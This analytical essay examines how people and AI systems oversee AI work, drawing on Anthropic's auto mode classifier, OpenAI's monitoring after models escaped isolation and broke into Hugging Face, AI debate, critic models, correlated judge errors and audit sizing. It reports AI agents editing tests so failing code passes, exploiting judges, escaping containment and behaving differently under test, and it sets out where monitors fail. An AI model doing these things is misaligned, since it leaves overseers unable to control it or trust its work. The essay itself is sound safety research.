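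The company gave safety and productivity as reasons. Its business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, though teams already using AI heavily may have been more likely to switch. Agents could also run for hours without waiting for someone to click. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether.

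Auto mode adds a check for engineers who would otherwise skip the approval prompts, but removes one for anyone who had been reading every prompt. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged this in their account of how they built it. They said auto mode was mainly for the first group, and called it "arguably" a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. They also tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

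By August the comparison was with the average user, who catches very little. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a default, and users can still switch back. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the default applies to careful users too, and a team that relied on one diligent colleague might not notice that the prompts had stopped.

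Auto mode leaves people with fewer and more meaningful decisions, so they have more time to think about each one. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 harmless actions would be blocked four times, compared with up to 1,000 prompts under manual approval. When blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

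The change also makes the classifier harder to check. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default inside the company too, so employees refuse fewer actions and this source of cases will shrink. A blind audit would replace it, but the auditors would need enough time to do better than the testers did.

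Some users already pay closer attention when more is at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all of his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each item himself.

### Judging before the code exists

In software development, human reviewers can rarely form a judgment before seeing the AI's output. A radiologist can assess an image without seeing the AI's assessment, but a code reviewer has nothing to assess until the AI has written something. A comparable independent judgment would require a second person to write the same program, which would undo most of the saving from using AI.

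People can still decide beforehand what a correct program would do. A programmer can write automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests that a person writes before the AI starts record a human judgment that the AI's work cannot influence. A written specification does the same less precisely, because a person or another AI has to interpret it.

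Tests have an advantage under cost pressure because a programmer can write a test once and run it on each later version of the code at almost no cost, whereas a radiologist has to read every new mammogram. If AI produces 45 times as much code, the tests can run 45 times as often without more labour. But new features need new tests, and a test finds only the kinds of error its writer thought of.

This protection can disappear without anyone formally ending it. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may misunderstand the task the same way in both, so the faulty code passes. An agent that can change existing tests can also make a failing program pass. A company that wants independent tests therefore has to record who wrote them and prevent the agent from editing them. Both are easier to verify than whether a reviewer paid attention.

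Permission rules are another judgment made in advance. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But users also judged in advance when they wrote rules that allowed almost any command, and Anthropic now suspends the broadest of these rules while auto mode is on.

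Reviewing plans falls in between. The AI writes the plan, so the reviewer's judgment isn't independent, but it comes before the code exists, when changing course is still easy. The 39% rejection rate suggests that a company with limited reviewing time might get more from having people read plans carefully than approve commands.

### When AI agents check each other

The growth in code would matter less if AI could take over reviewing it. Companies are already experimenting with teams of agents that divide up a task and review one another's work, but adding reviewers to such a team does not necessarily make the result safer.

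*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

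Teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But in a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

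The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents assigned to write one part of the program were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they noticed less often that it would miss sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4.

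That explanation is plausible but not proven. Another Claude model identified these behaviours from the agents' records, and it had been given each program's results. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer its own reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Unlike the two radiologists in double reading, these reviewers were mostly approving separate pieces, and a program can miss sick patients even if every piece works as intended.

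In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, and then made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. It worked on the news task too, except with Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

The two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead got the team to test the whole program and fix the problems it found. The document hardly affected testing, but it led the agents to make more cautious choices. It set a standard before there was any code to defend, as a test written in advance does.

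These were AI agents, so the results cannot show how human reviewers behave. But the results resemble those of Liu and Wu's experiment, in which physicians did best when reminded of their own responsibility at the moment they disagreed with the AI. One of the existing programmers took on the role, so the team needed no extra member, which is encouraging for an organisation trying to save money.

### What OpenAI added after an incident

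Oversight can also expand while a company is under pressure to move quickly. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, AI models at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by slowing its research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published it in August, the company's largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

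Most of that monitoring is automated. Simple detectors monitor the models continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. For the most serious alerts, the system pages OpenAI's staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

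People therefore review only the cases the AI found most worrying, as with a safety net in mammography. The rule also makes stopping work the default when people are unsure.

A second incident tested these arrangements on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account of what followed. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after the system's alert, about five times as long as the August rule allowed for clearing an alert.

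Detection was fast, and most of the delay came after a person was involved. Some of that delay may have been technical. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system can shorten every part of the delay except the time people take to decide.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to the September incident. On 18 November, OpenAI set out its revised procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release.

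These reviews reserve human judgment for a few important decisions. OpenAI says that models in training take far too many actions for people to look at each one. Even when staff use its coding agent, Codex, the company generally requires an automated check of risky actions.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Like writing a specification, this commits people to a position before they see the result. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

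A company is more likely to keep an expensive check if it bears the harm from failures, which helps explain why OpenAI paid for its new procedures. When an AI breaks into another company's systems, its developer bears much of the harm through legal claims, lost trust and regulatory scrutiny. A missed cancer does much less harm to the operator. The OpenAI episode is good evidence that a company will accept delays after a visible failure that it can be blamed for. It is weaker evidence about slow or hidden failures, and the new procedures are only a few months old.

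Outsiders also have limited ways to check whether staff follow them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

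## What the evidence implies for overseeing advanced AI systems

Radiologists, nurses and programmers can usually do the task they are checking, given enough time. Developers of the most capable AI systems also need people to judge work that those people could not produce or fully check themselves. Scalable oversight methods usually give the human judge help from another AI, so it again matters whether the human forms a judgment before seeing what the AI says.

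Many of these judgments also become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. One radiologist's mistake affects one woman, but if raters keep making the same mistake, the model can learn to exploit it.

### AI critiques for human raters

OpenAI researchers published an early test of AI critiques in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code from ChatGPT. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code, then compared CriticGPT with human reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. Reviewers working alone took a median of about 50 minutes per example and still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs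 than CriticGPT did. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time.

Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT judged after the AI, since its comments were already on the form when they started. They often kept or deleted those comments and less often added their own. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The human mainly filtered out false alarms, as the second readers did when they could see an AI's marks on mammograms.

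A blind first review would take about 50 minutes per answer, or more than 800 hours for 1,000 answers. Reviewers would spend some of that time anyway, so the added time would be less than the total.

McAleese and colleagues also tried something close to a safety net, running CriticGPT on training answers that a human rater had already called flawless. When CriticGPT objected, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that a problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated only 6% similarly poorly. The gap overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, and the reviewers could see its objections. Still, the procedure keeps the first human judgment independent and adds human work only where the AI disagrees.

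### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so a person could pick the right answer even if they couldn't find it alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on members of the public. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers had made sure about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI argued for one of the answers, accuracy did not improve (51.3%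 before, 48.8% after).

Answering first took participants very little time because they only stated what they already believed. Their answers show who later changed their mind, but are a poor check on an AI that has studied the subject. A first judgment good enough to check such an AI would need an expert or hours of research, which debate is meant to avoid. The experiment also cannot show whether answering first made people better judges, because everyone in it did so.

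Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Voting separately keeps judges somewhat independent, but using several judges multiplies the human labour.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues from theory that debate could need little labour, because a judge may have to inspect only a small part of it to decide correctly. In practice, more than four in ten of Carro and colleagues' participants were still wrong after reading the whole debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares oversight methods in four games. Debate did best against an AI of a given strength, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

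Developers could save labour by using a weaker AI as the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, did not clearly help most other AI judges, and lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The results look better when debate is used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when trained without debate, but the judge remained reliable throughout training with debate. The researchers could check the judge's reliability because they knew the right answers, but developers often won't know them.

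### Sending uncertain cases to people

A third method divides cases by the AI's confidence, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, some of which were factually wrong. An AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid assessments that agreed with the most common one. People rated the same sentences without seeing the AI's ratings.

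| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 the AI was least sure of |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Blind judgment adds no extra labour on the 280 uncertain sentences, because people have to rate them anyway. The extra labour comes from extending it to the rest. Raters averaged about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence had 5.5 usable ratings on average, so having people rate every sentence would take about 420 hours, compared with about 60 for the uncertain ones alone. In later experiments limited to less certain sentences, raters managed only about 14 an hour, perhaps partly because most also had AI material to read. At that speed, the uncertain sentences would take about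 110 hours, still about three-quarters less than the 420 hours for rating everything.

Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw. When the AI's verdict came with its reasoning or confidence, people did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. When they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). An AI can therefore save people research without telling them what to conclude. Their judgment is not fully independent, because the AI chose the evidence, and a model trained to win approval could learn to choose misleading evidence.

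The evidence stopped helping once raters had gained practice and the average rater's unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than they were with no help. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part in that experiment. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

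The larger problem is the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so more than half of its errors would never reach a person.

How much human review an operator needs depends on both an AI's average accuracy and how reliably it detects its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy could pay for about a third more human review.

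### Where mammography stops being a guide

Missed cancers usually come to light, so a screening programme can count interval cancers and find out, years later, whether dropping a reader did harm. But if an AI leaves an important objection out of a research plan, people may never notice. Jain and colleagues expect even researchers to find it harder to establish the right answers as AI raters become hard to tell apart from experts.

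Tumours also look much the same from one year to the next, so past results remain informative. But AI developers release new models every few months and give them new kinds of work. Jain and colleagues' conclusions about which help was useful changed because the raters had practised, even though the task stayed the same. So a developer would have to repeat its checks much more often than a screening programme does.

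Unlike tumours, AI models can behave differently when someone is checking them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models can now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This does not mean that most AI errors are deliberate. But a model trained to satisfy a judge will tend to make the mistakes that the judge overlooks, and an independent human judgment is least useful against those mistakes.

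Finally, radiologists can read mammograms well, but many of the people who oversee advanced AI will be much worse than the AI at the task they are judging, and some may be unable to do it at all.

The evidence on budgets, quotas and careless checking applies better to AI oversight because it is about how people and organisations behave. An engineer with too much code to review has much the same reasons to skim as a radiologist with too many images.

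### Persuasive AI is a reason to judge first

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly an AI's arguments can change people's opinions. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

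Persuasion depended closely on how many checkable claims a persuader made, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A reviewer who reads an AI's long justification before examining its work could be misled in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors as possible targets of a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its overseers' goals.

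A reviewer who judges first forms at least one judgment before reading the AI's arguments. However, participants in these experiments also recorded an opinion first, and many still changed it. An organisation would get more protection by keeping the first judgment and sending disagreements to someone who has not yet read the AI's arguments.

Limiting how much the AI may write would be cheaper. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A length limit would also save reviewers time, though it could cut out information they need.

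Opinions on policy are probably easier to shift than judgments about code, because a reviewer can test code. The effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. But this fading does not help a reviewer who approves an action the same day.

### When people cannot do the task

Judging first is of little use if the person can only guess. In the earlier example, an AI with 98% accuracy was wrong in about 6% of its disagreements with a person who was right 75% of the time, or three times its overall error rate. A person who guesses disagrees with the same AI on half of all cases, and the AI is wrong in only 2% of them, so selecting these cases for review is no better than selecting cases at random.

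People can still be useful when they perform worse than the AI. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system that checks the claims in research papers. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers before seeing any AI output. They found 68.3% of the claims on a combined list, while the AI found 88.1%. Yet the AI covered only 77.2% of the confirmed issues the students had raised, so a journal that relied on the AI alone would have missed nearly a quarter of them.

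Organisations therefore need to measure whether people can do a task before paying for independent judgments on it. People who cannot judge the whole task may still be able to judge part of it, such as whether a quotation supports a claim, before seeing the AI's conclusion.

### Can a second AI supply the independence?

A second AI can make its own judgment before seeing the first AI's output. This requires computing power but no human labour, so the check could easily survive a tight budget. The check is much less useful if both AIs make the same mistakes.

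Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens. They asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared the judges' errors. To work out how many independent judges a group is worth, they used this formula:

*effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The main group had ten judges, made up of five small models each prompted in two ways. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the group was equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

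More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8.

Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but did not always make the majority vote more accurate. Six leading models and five small ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

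Other studies also find that AI models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent.

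Sending a case to a second AI may also fail to catch the first one's confident mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), other AI judges repeated nearly all of one judge's confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a system that accepts an AI's verdict when the AI is confident and refers other cases onward. The paper warns against letting any automated judge decide important matters alone.

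An AI can also rely too much on another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing.

False assurances did more damage than false warnings. When the notes given to one model, deepseek-chat, falsely said that a missing check was present, it found 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same code. When the notes falsely warned that a check was missing, the model looked for the check, usually found it, and became more accurate. When the researchers asked it to verify each note separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often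 did not check.

If an organisation wants to show reviewers some AI output before they make their own judgment, warnings may do less harm than reassurances such as a "normal" label on a mammogram.

Liu and Gao then tested a commit-first procedure, in which the model gave a verdict before seeing the notes and then reconsidered it. In a development test, this raised accuracy under false assurances by only about 5 percentage points. Like the human participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the model could still give way after making a first judgment.

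A separate check of each note worked better. The model compared the notes with the code in one call, then made its judgment in a second call after seeing which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of code samples, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could have been chance. The procedure doubled the number of calls to the model but required no human work.

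Organisations should save and compare the verdicts their AI reviewers give before seeing the other system's conclusions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, an AI gave the same answers as a physician far more often when it had already seen the physician's answers. Even separate AI verdicts are only partly independent, so people still need to check some cases where the AIs agree.

### How many cases a blind audit needs

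The size of a blind audit depends on how common serious errors are and how well reviewers catch them. Suppose a fraction p of the AI's decisions contain a serious error, and a reviewer who cannot see the AI's answer catches a fraction c of the errors in the cases they read. Each random read finds an error with probability p × c. The number of reads needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

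*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × c)*

If 0.5% of decisions contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 70% of them, n is 855. The number grows quickly for rarer errors or weaker reviewers:

| Decisions with a serious error | Reads needed if the reviewer catches 70% | Reads needed if the reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 427 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 200 | 855 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,279 | 29,956 |
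| 1 in 10,000 | 42,795 | 299,572 |

The second reviewer is not unrealistically bad. The testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The number of cases people must read for an audit hardly depends on how many decisions the AI makes. An audit of 855 cases could serve for 10,000 decisions, where it would cover 8.6% of them, or for a million, where it would cover less than 0.1%. Reading 855 cases would take about 34 hours at the speed of Jain and colleagues' raters, or about 710 hours at 50 minutes each, the median for McAleese and colleagues' code reviewers. A software company might accept 710 hours of review once a year, but probably not once a week.

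The total cost also includes settling disputes. If reviewers wrongly disagree with the AI on 5% of the sound decisions, an audit of 855 decisions produces about 43 false disputes for every 3 real errors it finds. Settling these disputes well may take longer than the original reads.

Finding one error is also easier than measuring the error rate. An audit of 855 cases would find three errors on average. If it found three, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of random reads needed as θ(1 − θ) ÷ τ², where θ is the error rate and τ is the acceptable standard error. Measuring a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take 4,975 reads, even with perfect reviewers.

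An AI judge can sometimes reduce that number. It rates a large set of cases, and people check a random subset to correct for its mistakes. According to the same paper, this costs less than a purely human audit only if the AI judge is cheap enough and its ratings need little correction. People should still judge the cases before seeing the AI's ratings, or their corrections will repeat some of its errors.

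An audit measures errors but prevents very few of them. If 0.5% of an AI's million decisions contain a serious error, that makes 5,000 errors, and an audit of 855 decisions finds about three. The audit protects people only if the operator acts on what it finds, for example by pausing the system or returning a type of case to human review. The operator could commit to such a response before knowing how much it would cost. Fixed rechecks of cervical smears have the same limit, though they can also discourage careless work.

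A random audit has an advantage if an AI behaves well only when it detects a test. The audited cases are real ones, and the operator can select them after the AI has acted, so the AI cannot predict which ones a person will read. The AI could still make errors that reviewers are unlikely to recognise, which would lower the catch rate and make the system look safer than it is.

### Safety nets and planted test cases

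Safety nets and planted tests are other ways to direct limited human attention:

| Design | When human labour grows | Can it stop an error before harm? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment on every case | With every case | Yes, if someone acts on disagreements | Errors that people cannot recognise |
| Blind audit | When operators want to detect rarer errors | Rarely | Most individual errors, and any that people cannot recognise |
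| Safety net | With every case, plus each alert | Yes, if the person accepts the alert | Errors that the AI does not notice |
| Planted test cases | With the number and difficulty of tests | No | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

A safety net works best where people already judge every case, as they did in PRAIM. Where AI makes most decisions alone, an operator would have to restore human judgment of each case before adding a safety net. A safety net also gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake, whereas a blind audit by a different reviewer might find it.

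Planted test cases, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, can supply the catch rate that the audit calculation needs. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. They would then need to read about 760 to 1,000 decisions in the audit to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1 decision in 200.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were more serious and harder to find than errors raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code. A reviewer's score on such bugs could understate how well they catch ordinary mistakes. If the planted errors are simple, the score could overstate how well the reviewer finds subtle ones.

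Producing good test cases also takes skilled labour, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. An operator can reduce the cost by reusing real errors from earlier audits, as long as the reviewers have not seen them.

Neither audits nor planted tests are enough for actions that could cause irreversible harm. Even reviewers who catch 70% of errors would have to read about 4.3 million decisions to have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in a million decisions. Operators have to require approval before such actions or prevent the AI from taking them.
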